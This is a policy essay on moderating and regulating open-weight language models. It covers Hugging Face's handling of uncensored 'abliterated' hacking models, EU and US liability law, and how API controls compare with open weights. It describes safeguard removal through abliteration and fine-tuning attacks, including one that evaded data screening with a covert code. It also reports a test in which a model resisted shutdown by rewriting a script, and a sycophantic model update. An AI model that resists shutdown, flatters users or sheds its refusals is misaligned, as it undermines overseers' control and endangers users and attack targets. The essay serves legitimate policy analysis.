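Both rules are easier to apply to ordinary software than to a language model. A moderator can infer a virus's purpose from its code, but a language model writes malicious code only when asked, and almost any model that programs well can do so. If the second rule covered every model that can write malicious code, Hugging Face would have to remove most of its best coding models. If it covered only models that do so unprompted, it would allow nearly all the stripped ones. In practice, the decision depends on the first rule and the word "designed".

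Before they publish, uploaders must also take "appropriate steps" to reduce the risk that others will use the upload to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. This duty does not mention hacking. Hugging Face can also moderate content outside its listed categories, but ConductAtlas notes that the clause sets no criteria or process for doing so. That flexibility is useful when a new danger appears, but it makes decisions hard for uploaders to predict.

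### Why models are hard to moderate

Gorwa and Veale distinguish between a model as content and a model as a tool, and each poses a separate problem for moderators. Models can memorise parts of their training text or reconstruct something close to it. Suppose a model trained on leaked emails reproduces a woman's home address when given the right prompt. The address would break Hugging Face's privacy rule, but a moderator who opened the model's files would see only numbers, and someone would have to guess the prompt to find the address.

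A model is a tool, so it can do more damage than a single harmful post. Gorwa and Veale note that someone can connect a model to an automated system and spread its output across the internet, as Kilcher did on a small scale. The same model may have legitimate uses, so moderators have to predict how strangers will use it. Removing specialised harmful models doesn't solve this, because a skilled abuser can start from a general-purpose one.

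These two problems require different evidence. A host can look for memorised content by testing the model, although it can't try every prompt. To judge a tool, it also needs to know who is likely to use it and what they could do without it. Hugging Face can see a model's name, description and download count, but not what people do with the files afterwards. The uploader's own words are therefore unusually important evidence, although the uploader can quickly change them.

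### The GLM-5.3 removal

In July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labelled "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic", according to Stokel-Walker. All three labels mean someone has removed the model's safeguards. Abliteration is the best-known method, and Heretic is a tool that automates the removal. In May, WYSU (2026), a US public radio station, reported more than 6,000 abliterated models on the site, up from about 600 in 2024. These are small numbers on a site with more than 3 million models, but they exclude models with safeguards removed that their uploaders didn't label.

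Most of these models are probably too weak to help much with a serious attack, but GLM-5.3 is an exception. Fasano and colleagues report that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation assessed it in September 2026 and described it as the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

In early October, Hugging Face removed a GLM-5.3 version whose name advertised it as "abliterated for offensive cyber". It left up another abliterated GLM-5.3 from the same uploader, along with models from other people that were marketed for hacking. The company did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had treated them differently.

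Three of the models still listed in November illustrate how hard it is to separate "unrestricted" from "designed for harm":

- **The same uploader's other GLM-5.3.** The name says that the safeguards are gone but doesn't mention attacks. Visitors must accept conditions before downloading. The uploader claims that the model refuses only 7.5 percent of harmful requests.
- **A GLM-5.3 derivative "built for offensive cybersecurity".** Its creators say that they have tested it producing working ransomware, programs that secretly record what a person types, and tools that guess passwords.
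- **A stripped model for "offensive security".** Professionals use this term for breaking into systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. Featherless (2026), which offers a version as a paid service, describes it as intended for research in controlled environments.

The second model is the easiest to judge because its creators advertise working ransomware, and the policy lists malware as an example of malicious code. The phrase "offensive cybersecurity" alone would not prove a harmful purpose, since authorised testers sometimes imitate criminals. If Hugging Face removed the October model because of how its uploader marketed it, it should remove this one too.

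The third model could be useful to professional testers, since an ordinary model may refuse to write an attack even when the client has agreed to it. Removing it would inconvenience those testers, but if it stays open to everyone, nothing holds users to "controlled environments". Requiring manual approval for access would be better than removing the model, provided that someone other than the uploader checked the applications.

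The first model shows the weakness of judging a model by its label. It may be about as capable as the one Hugging Face removed, and a different name doesn't make it safer. If the name decides which models are restricted, uploaders will quickly learn to choose blander ones. A better rule would consider what the model can do. Hugging Face could require manual approval for any stripped version of a model that can build complete attacks, whatever its name, and leave the thousands of weaker models alone. It would need to test models or rely on published evaluations, but only a few open models have reached that level, even if each has many altered copies.

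### Does hosting them lower the barrier?

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that the collection was "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He accepted that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but thought distributing the results to everyone was a different matter. George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, called abliterated models "certainly problematic".

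Woodward's distinction is persuasive. Stripping the safeguards from GLM-5.3 costs about $1,200, which would not stop an organised gang. It might well stop a teenager or an impulsive former employee, who would also have to learn how to do it. Taking down the stripped model therefore hinders people with little money, skill or patience much more than it hinders experienced attackers. How much it reduces the total harm depends on which group causes more of it.

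Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed Heretic, calls safety training "censorship". In Stokel-Walker's report he says that removing it only "turns a model into an answering machine". A stripped model does nothing until someone asks it a question, and many of those questions are innocent. A nurse may need to know a lethal dose, and a novelist may want a convincing racist character. But a stripped model that can write a working attack is more dangerous than one that can't, so his argument is a better defence of stripping small models than of stripping GLM-5.3.

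Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, argues that defenders need models that don't refuse. When AI agents attacked the company in 2026, it turned to Chinese open models after the safeguards on American ones hindered its defence. Delangue told Fortune (*Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI*, 2026) that a team in the middle of an incident can't have its tools "refusing to examine malicious payloads". His business depends on open models, but the problem he describes is real. It doesn't by itself justify letting strangers download the same tools without any checks, because a hospital's security team, for example, could apply for a gated model in advance and keep a copy ready.

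Andrew Arditi's research helped lay the groundwork for abliteration. In 2024 he and his colleagues found that a small part of a model's internal machinery could determine whether the model refused a request. The finding helps researchers understand how refusal works, but it also helps others switch it off. Arditi told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn" about the models that people have since made.

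### GitHub and Civitai

GitHub, which hosts software code, applies a broader test of purpose for some harms. It bans projects that "encourage, promote, support, or suggest in any way" the use of AI to make child sexual abuse material, violent extremist propaganda or sexual images of people without their consent. GitHub's *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* explains that staff consider how a project is configured and marketed, what its documentation and links contain, and what help its maintainers give users. A project with a harmless name could therefore still be banned if its instructions linked to a forum for abusers.

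Hugging Face could judge hacking models in the same way. When deciding about the second of the uploader's two GLM-5.3 versions, moderators could consider how that person had advertised the first. GitHub's rule would not settle the case, because it doesn't cover malicious code or ordinary hate speech.

When only one site tightens its rules, users can move banned models to another. In May 2025, under pressure from payment processors, the image-model host Civitai banned models that imitate real people and deleted at least 50,000 of them. Users then uploaded more than 5,000 of these to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Some of the rest may have moved to other sites, but the ban probably made many harder to find. The case also shows that payment processors can change a host's rules faster than its critics can.

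Hugging Face relies heavily on complaints to enforce its rules. In July 2025, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found models for making sexual images of celebrities, which the content policy already forbade. The company had not removed these models before the reporters identified them, and it then removed only some.

### Hosts that also run models

A host has much more control when it runs a model than when it only distributes the files. Hugging Face's Spaces service runs apps that people use in a web browser. The company can stop an app for everyone, and the app's owner can add a filter that visitors cannot remove. After reports about one Space, a staff member told its owner to add safeguards. In *Illegal or restricted content*, no-mad wrote that "as the provider of the service, you are responsible".

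Many owners of image tools on Hugging Face have not added moderation. The European nonprofit AI Forensics found any in only 3 percent of the tools it audited. In July 2026 it tried a simple request on the site's nine most popular image editors, and seven removed the clothes from a picture of a woman. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) reports these results, which concern image tools rather than language models. The European Commission said it was examining the results (Brandstätter, 2026, *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content*).

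Other companies run open models for paying customers. One developer made the original version of the "offensive security" model on Featherless, another removed its refusals, and a third account published the version that Featherless runs. Customers need neither the skill to remove a model's refusals nor the hardware to run it, so a paid service can make such a model easier to use than a download page does. But Featherless, unlike a host that only distributes files, could refuse a customer or stop running the model.

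Another company sells access to a version of GLM-5.3 with its safeguards removed. Its website, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, is aimed at security testers, moderation teams, researchers and defence contractors. Customers write their own rules for what the model may do, and can give each project a separate access key and audit its use. This could suit a moderation team that needs thousands of examples of racist abuse to train a detector but wants to block everything else. But it depends on the customer's honesty, because the person writing the rules may intend harm. The company also advertises that it keeps no customer data by default, which protects confidential work but would make misuse harder to investigate. It would be sensible to require the company to check customers before giving them a key.

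### Nvidia's purchase

Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, has agreed to buy Hugging Face for nearly $13 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the site "will remain an open platform for the entire AI ecosystem", as Semafor's *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for nearly $13 billion* reports. So far there is no public sign that the deal has changed how the site moderates models. ConductAtlas had found no new version of the content policy by late October, and in November Stokel-Walker still found models marketed for hacking.

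Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run downloaded models, so it benefits from a large and open collection. But it also has a valuable reputation and close dealings with governments, and a serious attack using a model from its own site would embarrass it. Gorwa and Veale argued in 2024 that hosts needed to put more resources into moderating models carefully and fairly. Hugging Face had only a small staff when it improvised its response to GPT-4chan, but an owner that can pay $13 billion for the site can also afford to hire people to test the most dangerous models on it.

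## EU and US law: who is answerable for an open model

When an open model causes harm, the developer, anyone who modified it, the host and the company running the app may all have had a chance to prevent it. Courts and regulators have to decide which of them must answer for it. People usually defend a choice by pointing to who had control over the harm, who could foresee it, or who benefited from the release.

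In the Chai case all three pointed to Chai, which ran the app, held the conversations and built a business on them. With gpt-oss they point to different companies. OpenAI tested what an attacker could turn the model into, so it could foresee misuse better than almost anyone, but it lost control of the weights when it published them. A small firm that builds a tutoring app on gpt-oss controls the app completely but may not know how the model behaves in a long conversation about despair. Nvidia benefits when people buy its chips to run the model but has no influence over the app.

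Benefiting from a model is a weak basis for liability on its own, because it would make chip makers and electricity companies pay for harm caused by strangers' chatbots. Holding developers liable only for dangers they know about can discourage testing, since they can avoid liability by not looking. Courts therefore usually ask what a careful developer should have foreseen. Control is the best basis for duties that continue after launch, such as watching for users in crisis, because only someone with access to the running app can perform them.

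### What the AI Act asks of developers

The EU's AI Act assigns duties before any harm occurs. Most of its rules for general-purpose models apply to the provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the European market under their own name. They apply even if the provider is based outside the EU or gives the model away for free. Under a rule of thumb in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model is general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. GPT-J took about a seventh of that, so these rules would probably not cover it.

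The European Commission's *Article 53* (text as of July 2026) exempts some open models from part of the list. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk". The Act uses this term for large-scale dangers to health, safety, rights or society from the most capable models.

| Duty | Closed model | Exempt open model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
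| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| A representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| A policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A public summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk assessment and reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

The exemption is based on the idea that an open release already makes a model transparent. But nobody can read the training data from the weights, so the training summary and the copyright policy are still required.

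The exemption removes a duty that would help a company like Chai, which needs to know a model's limitations. But to qualify for the exemption, the developer must still publish some of this information. The European Commission's guidelines (2025) list the minimum, which includes the model's capabilities, its limitations and the technical means needed to build it into a product. A model card that says only that a model "may generate harmful content" arguably doesn't meet this minimum.

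### How a model loses the exemption

A developer can lose the exemption because of its licence terms. The Commission rules out licences that allow only research, forbid redistribution or require extra permission above a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licences require such permission above 700 million monthly users. The Commission accepts narrow safety restrictions if they are proportionate and address a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. It is more permissive on this point than the Open Source Initiative. BLOOM's blanket ban on medical advice would be harder to justify as proportionate than a ban on helping people build weapons.

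Charging for the model also ends the exemption, and so does making it available only on a website that charges for access or shows paid advertisements. A developer can still sell optional services, so a company like Moonshot could offer a paid API alongside its free weights.

The Commission allows developers to gate access to a model by verifying users for security, as long as they don't discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. But it treats collecting personal data as a form of payment unless the developer uses the data only to keep the model secure. An uploader who used a Hugging Face gate to build a marketing list could therefore lose the exemption.

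An open model loses the exemption if it poses systemic risk, however generous its licence. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to qualify if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Meta used nearly four times that amount to train Llama 3.1 405B. A provider can argue that its model is less capable than the figure suggests, but it can't avoid the classification by promising safeguards.

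This limit on the exemption is sensible, because publishing a model's weights makes it easier to study but no less dangerous. But some of the extra duties fit open weights poorly. For example, providers must protect a model against theft, which matters before release but achieves nothing once anyone can download the files.

### When a modifier takes on the developer's duties

The Act does not specify when someone who fine-tunes a model becomes a provider, as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out. Under the Commission's guidelines, the modification must use more than a third of the computing that went into the original model.

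Very few modifications come close to the compute threshold that would make the modifier a provider. The fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* used about 0.06 percent of the compute used to train the original model, roughly 1/600 of the threshold. Removing a model's refusals can take even less compute.

The threshold protects a university that teaches a model a neglected language, but it is a poor measure of danger. The Commission calls it only "indicative". The Commission's underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and a version of GLM-5.3 stripped of its safeguards could plausibly meet that test. However, the Commission's FAQ describes the one-third rule as the specific circumstance in which a modifier becomes a provider, so an uploader below the threshold would have good reason to object to being treated as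 one. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

A modifier who crosses the threshold must document only the changes and the new training data. If the original model had systemic risk, the modifier also takes on the duties to assess and reduce that risk.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers a year later. Providers of models released before the duties began have until August 2027 to bring those models into compliance. OpenAI published gpt-oss on August 5, 2025, so the extension does not cover it.

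The Commission can demand information, test a model, require safety measures, order a provider to withdraw or recall the model, and fine the provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, its staff prefer to start with technical discussions. A recall would not reach the copies of an open model that people already have, so the Commission's most useful opportunity to act is before release.

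In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus package. The package left the exemption for open models unchanged but postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) adds that the package bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexually explicit content from December 2, 2026.

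Separate rules cover finished AI systems, such as chatbots. Systems released under free licences are generally outside the Act, but Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* lists exceptions for high-risk systems, prohibited practices and systems with transparency duties. The last exception includes chatbots and AI companions, because people must be told that they are talking to a machine, even when the system uses an open model.

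### Compensation under the Product Liability Directive

The AI Act lets regulators fine a company, while the European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), lets injured people seek compensation. It makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were not careless. The directive now covers software and applies to products placed on the market after December 8, 2026. Each member country has to pass its own law to put it into effect. Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by December 4, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

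A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts consider its foreseeable uses and the needs of its intended users, which would matter for an app advertised to lonely people. The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or causal link that the person has shown to be likely.

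The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, so it could help a vulnerable user or a bereaved family. It offers much less to a person who reads racist abuse, because discrimination alone does not count as damage. A hospital could not claim for computers that an attacker disabled, because only individuals can claim.

The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) does not cover free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside commercial activity. Its recitals, which are explanatory notes, add that uploading software to an open repository is not commercial by itself. If a company builds such software into a product, the company, not the volunteer who wrote the software, is liable for its defects. Under this rule, a company in Chai's position, rather than a non-profit developer in EleutherAI's,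 would be liable for defects in a model like GPT-J.

Alibaba and Moonshot are harder to classify, because they give weights away while selling access to their models. The directive covers free products supplied as part of a business, and its recitals give sponsoring campaigns as an example. A court could reasonably decide that free weights that promote a paid API are covered too. The developer could then be liable as the manufacturer of a defective component, alongside the company that built the app.

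The developer might reply that weights are not a product. The recitals count AI systems as software but exclude information from what counts as a product, including "the mere source code of software". Weights are a file of numbers that do nothing until a program runs them, so they resemble both software and information. This argument would not help the app company, which supplies a working system.

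Under the directive, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes its manufacturer. But a manufacturer keeps control if it "authorises or consents to" the modification, and an open licence gives everyone permission to modify the model. According to the recitals, a manufacturer does not consent to the integration of a component merely by making it technically possible or failing to prohibit it. An open licence goes further by expressly permitting modification, though it would be strange if that left a developer in control of thousands of strangers' versions.

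Standard disclaimers won't settle these questions in a developer's favour. Software under the Apache and MIT licences comes "as is", without promises about its quality, but under the directive no contract can limit a manufacturer's liability to an injured person.

### What a host owes under the Digital Services Act

If a developer uploads a model to someone else's repository, the European Commission's guidelines treat the developer, not the host, as the provider.

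The host's main duties come from the Digital Services Act. Hugging Face is not liable for illegal material that a user uploads as long as it doesn't know about the material and acts quickly once it finds out. Governments cannot require it to monitor everything on the site. It must give people a way to report illegal material and must explain removals to the uploader. Platforms larger than a small business must also handle complaints about their decisions and cooperate with outside dispute bodies. Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have much stricter duties, including regular assessments of systemic risks, once the Commission designates them as very large.

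This system works better for illegal posts than for models. A post that incites hatred may be a crime in Germany, but a model able to write such a post is not necessarily illegal. If someone had complained about GPT-4chan, Hugging Face would have had to decide whether the law covered the model. Complaints about tools that undress people in photographs have had a firmer basis since December 2, because the amended AI Act bans such systems.

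### Negligence, products and Section 230 in the United States

The United States has no general federal law on compensation for harm from AI, so most claims depend on state law. In a negligence case, the injured person must show that the defendant owed them reasonable care, failed to take it and thereby caused the harm. An app company that ignores users in crisis is an obvious defendant. The developer of the underlying model can argue that the harm resulted from decisions others made after the release, and its strongest defence is usually that it could not have foreseen those decisions.

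Product liability can apply even when a company was not careless, but courts have long doubted whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against Character Technologies, which runs a companion app, after the suicide of a 14-year-old boy. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also let claims proceed against Google, which had allegedly supplied a component. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury or appeals court tested these rulings. The claims against Google relied on its close involvement with the app's maker, so the case is weak support for suing a model developer that did not know about the app using its model.

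Section 230, part of a 1996 law, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Hugging Face can probably rely on it for most uploads, although a plaintiff could argue that a working model is a tool rather than information. A company whose chatbot writes the harmful reply has a weaker claim, because the law does not protect a party that helped create the content. Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch made a similar point about AI-generated text at a 2023 hearing, but the Court decided that case without settling the question.

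California has more specific laws, several of which took effect in January 2026. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. They must publish a report when they release the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The largest must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The act has no exemption for open weights, but it does little to protect a single user in despair because it concerns disasters, such as one that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people.

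Another California law requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including referral to a crisis service. People injured by a violation can sue. A third law stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

### Federal policy on open weights

In its July 2024 report, NTIA advised the government to monitor open models and prepare to act, but not to restrict them yet. It did not treat marginal risk as an excuse for carelessness, and warned that distributing an unsafe system is not wise just because equally unsafe ones exist.

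The government has since gained much more influence over closed models. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). No developer could disable published weights this way. According to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang 2026), Washington also has no legal tool for controlling them. A rule issued in January 2025 would not have applied to published weights, and the government withdrew it before it took effect.

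*US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) argues that a voluntary federal programme for reviewing advanced models also appears to leave out open weights, and that this is a mistake. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 broke into an outside company's systems during a security test, and Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version. MacCarthy argues that a model should not be tested less because its developer has decided to publish its weights.

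MacCarthy is right about that, but his answer to the main objection is less convincing. Critics say reviewing an open model is pointless because users can remove its safeguards. He replies that people can remove a closed model's safeguards too, but this overlooks that the closed model's provider can notice and close the user's account. A better reply is that reviewers can test the open model with its refusals removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

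MacCarthy would also ban models that fail a review. He argues that a ban could reach hosts such as Hugging Face and cloud companies that rent out computers. This is plausible for the largest models, which need expensive hardware, but much less so for one that runs on a laptop and circulates by torrent.

### China's unwritten limits

China encourages open release but has not settled its limits. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi Jinping called in July 2026 for "open source and openness", but also for security and control. China has detailed rules for AI services offered to the public at home, particularly on political content, but its rules for publishing weights are still only proposals. Cheung and Wang describe one from Chen Bing, a legal scholar, under which developers would register ordinary open models and submit frontier ones to a security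 assessment and export controls. Developers could publish technology that bears on national security only in limited ways, if at all. The Ministry of Commerce has already discussed limits on the most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. Webster expects officials to intervene only if security risks that they can't reduce outweigh the commercial and diplomatic benefits of open release. Until they do, companies largely decide for themselves whether to set conditions such as DeepSeek's.

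### A companion app in two legal systems

Suppose a small European company downloads a free model from Hugging Face in January 2027 and fine-tunes it on romantic fiction, using 0.1 percent of the computing that went into training the original. It sells the result as a companion app in the EU and California. The original model's developer is a large company that publishes the weights under Apache 2.0 and also sells API access. A 25-year-old user with depression tells her companion that she wants to hurt herself. It encourages her, and she is seriously injured.

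| Party | In the EU | In California |
|---|---|---|
| App company | Must tell users that they are talking to AI; owes compensation if the app is defective, even if it was careful | Must have a crisis procedure; faces claims for violating that duty, for negligence and possibly for a defective product |
| Developer | Owes the AI Act duties for its model; owes compensation only if the free release was commercial and the model itself was defective | Owes reports if the model is above the frontier threshold; faces uncertain negligence and product claims |
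| Host | Must act on reports of illegal material | Probably has immunity under Section 230 |

The app company has the weakest position under both EU and US law. In Europe, a companion that encourages self-harm plainly lacks the safety its users can expect. The company might also have broken the AI Act's ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities. The Act covers systems that distort people's behaviour even if nobody intended it, which BLOOM's licence does not. It is unclear whether a chatbot "exploits" a vulnerability by agreeing with everything.

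Whether the developer shares the liability depends partly on where the defect came from. Testers could investigate this by running the same crisis conversations on the original model and the app. If the original encouraged self-harm in 2 percent of conversations and the app in 23 percent, most of the problem came from the fine-tuning, and the developer could argue that the defect probably did not exist when it released the weights. If both rates were 23 percent, that defence would fail. A developer that had kept its own test results could make this comparison quickly, so careful testing could help its defence as well as expose it to liability.

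If the app company went bankrupt, the user might receive nothing unless the developer were also liable. Under the directive, two companies liable for the same damage can each owe the full amount, so she could then seek all of it from the developer.

No European court has decided whether free model weights that promote a paid service are commercial, whether weights are a product, or whether an open licence counts as consent to modification. No court could have decided these questions under the new rules, because they do not yet apply. US courts have not settled how far Section 230 covers text a chatbot generates, or whether a developer owes a duty of care to the users of an app it did not build.

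### Would liability end open release?

Many developers fear that liability for other people's apps would make open release impossible. A company that sells API access can include the cost of lawsuits in its price, but one that gives away weights earns nothing from most users and cannot repair their copies. If it had to pay for every resulting injury, its risk would be unlimited, and the sensible decision would be to keep the weights private. Researchers, clinics and small businesses would lose the most from that decision.

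The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li made a similar argument in 2024 against SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models responsible for preventing catastrophic harm. She objected that developers can't predict every use of a model and that the bill would cripple open-source work. The bill's supporters had already amended it so that developers would have to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled. The governor vetoed the bill, so its effect on developers is unknown. Legal risk can affect a release, however. Meta withheld its multimodal Llama models from the EU in 2024, citing unpredictable regulation, but continued to publish them elsewhere.

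Supporters of AI liability usually reply that other manufacturers are already liable for their products. In October 2026, members of the European Parliament disagreed over whether to bring back separate liability rules for AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, quotes a Green member: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative."

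The comparison suits a chatbot that encourages self-harm in ordinary use, but not a model that a stranger has altered to write ransomware, which is more like a charger rebuilt as a weapon. People who argue that liability would end open release assume that developers would have to pay in both cases. If developers are liable only for defects that were present at release and that reasonable testing would have revealed, they face a much smaller risk, which they can reduce by testing and cover with insurance.

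Making only the app company liable also has drawbacks. The company may have no money to pay damages, and every company using the same model would have to find and fix a fault that the developer could have fixed once. The EU's exception for non-commercial software still leaves volunteers and most non-profit developers free to publish. The case for holding a company liable for an open model it profits from is strong when the model is dangerous in ordinary use, but weak when someone had to remove its safeguards first.

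## Open weights and API access compared, control by control

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it hands most of its post-release controls to whoever downloads the model. OpenAI can watch for ChatGPT users in crisis and change the model they talk to, but it can do neither for someone running gpt-oss at home. Publishing weights also gives users and researchers freedoms that an API provider can refuse or take away.

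| Control | Who holds it with API access | Who holds it after a download | Does the developer's control survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters | The provider | Whoever runs the model | No |
| Monitoring | The provider | Whoever runs the model | No |
| Identity checks | The provider | The developer or host, at the download page | Only for people who download from that page |
| Bans | The provider | A deployer, for its own users | No |
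| Repair | The provider, for everyone at once | Each person or company with a copy | Only as an offer of a newer version |
| Withdrawal | The provider | Nobody, though a host can end new downloads | No |
| Outside research | The provider, who sets the terms | Anyone with the skill and hardware | No |
| Privacy of prompts | The provider | Whoever runs the model | No |
| Continuity | The provider | Whoever has a copy | No |

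Even a company that runs an open model as a service has less control over its customers than a closed provider does, because a customer who dislikes its rules can download the same weights and run the model themselves.

### Filters

Concordia AI measured how much filters changed the behaviour of DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, an open-weight model that DeepSeek released in August 2026. According to Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), Concordia tested the model with and without additional guardrails, running 36 evaluations: 16 of what it could do, 13 of how it tended to behave, and seven of how well it withstood attacks.

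Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that the model's rates of shutdown resistance, 40 percent without guardrails and 12 percent with them, come from one of these evaluations. The nonprofit Palisade Research published a well-known test of this kind in 2025. A model works through simple maths problems on a computer and learns partway through that a script will shut the computer down before the model finishes. The model can let the script run or rewrite it.

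Concordia advises caution about the two percentages because the model often recognised that it was being tested, which makes them poor estimates of its behaviour in ordinary use. The difference between them is more informative, since Concordia used the same model both times and changed only the guardrails around it. Concordia's summary doesn't identify who supplied those guardrails. If they are part of DeepSeek's own service, a company that downloads the weights will have to find or build replacements.

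Concordia also attacked the model with prompts adapted to get around the safeguards. Safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails improved the model's resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, and helped most with biological risks. Concordia worked through an API and could not alter the weights, so its results without guardrails are close to what a freshly downloaded model would produce. A copy fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests could behave much worse.

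DeepSeek commissioned this evaluation from Concordia, but the two agreed the fee in advance and DeepSeek could not change the findings. Concordia concluded that the model's dangerous abilities were below those of the best open and closed models, but its results on safeguards were less favourable, which makes the whole evaluation easier to trust.

Casper and colleagues think publishing filters alongside open weights can still be very valuable. A school that downloads a model would probably keep the filter, although an attacker would delete it.

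### Monitoring, identity checks and bans

An API provider can also look for patterns across many requests. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used its closed model, Claude, for espionage against about thirty organisations. AI agents carried out 80 to 90 percent of each operation, and people stepped in at four to six decision points per intrusion, according to ISACA's *AI driven ransomware fuels rise in new cyberthreat groups*. Anthropic noticed the activity, banned the accounts and warned the affected organisations.

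Monitoring worked here, but only after the group had broken into a few of its targets. Anthropic gave the campaign its maximum risk score of 100, although the attackers used no more techniques than many medium-risk groups. They stood out because they had built software around Claude to link the stages of an attack. A provider sees the requests but may not see the software that sends them, and Anthropic expects that it will become harder to judge how dangerous people are from what they ask a model to do.

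If the group had downloaded an open model, no provider would have seen its requests. The targets might still have found traces of the break-in on their own computers, but nobody could have closed the group's account or searched a provider's logs for other victims. Researchers are working on partial substitutes. Casper's talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* describes hidden marks that identify individual copies of a model, and methods for working out which model another was fine-tuned from. These might help an investigator trace a model after an attack, but they would not prevent the attack.

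People can also get around a provider's identity checks by using someone else's account. An API key is a string of characters that the provider uses to identify which customer to bill, so anyone who steals one looks like that customer. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes a flaw in LiteLLM, a program that companies use to connect to several AI providers. Attackers exploited it within 36 hours and targeted databases that held the companies' keys. Checking a customer's passport at sign-up doesn't prevent such theft. But the provider can cut off the thief's access to the model by canceling the key once somebody notices, whereas nobody can revoke a copy of open weights that has already been downloaded.

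Fine-tuning services are another weak point. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's own service to undo the refusal training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, with ten examples and for less than 20 cents. A provider can screen the training data, but in 2024 Danny Halawi and colleagues evaded such screening. They used harmless text to teach GPT-4 a secret code, then trained it on harmful requests and answers written in the code. Anyone inspecting those examples would have seen gibberish, and the finished model acted on 99 percent of harmful requests in the code. Safeguards can therefore be almost as easy to remove through a fine-tuning API as from open weights, although the provider can still delete the altered model.

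### Repair and withdrawal

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows how quickly a provider can spread a fault and then remove it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began sending out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that the model was validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions. Late that night OpenAI reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

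Several expert testers told OpenAI that the new version felt slightly off, but it scored well on the company's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and decided to launch. One likely cause of the sycophancy was a new training signal that rewarded answers that users gave a thumbs-up. Chai had made a similar mistake when it judged replies by whether people kept talking.

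If gpt-oss had the same fault, OpenAI could publish a corrected version and urge people to switch. Each deployer would have to hear about it, test it and install it, and a hobbyist who had stopped following the news might never do so. Many people also use altered copies. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without safeguards have appeared since its release. Their makers removed the safeguards on purpose and are unlikely to want them restored.

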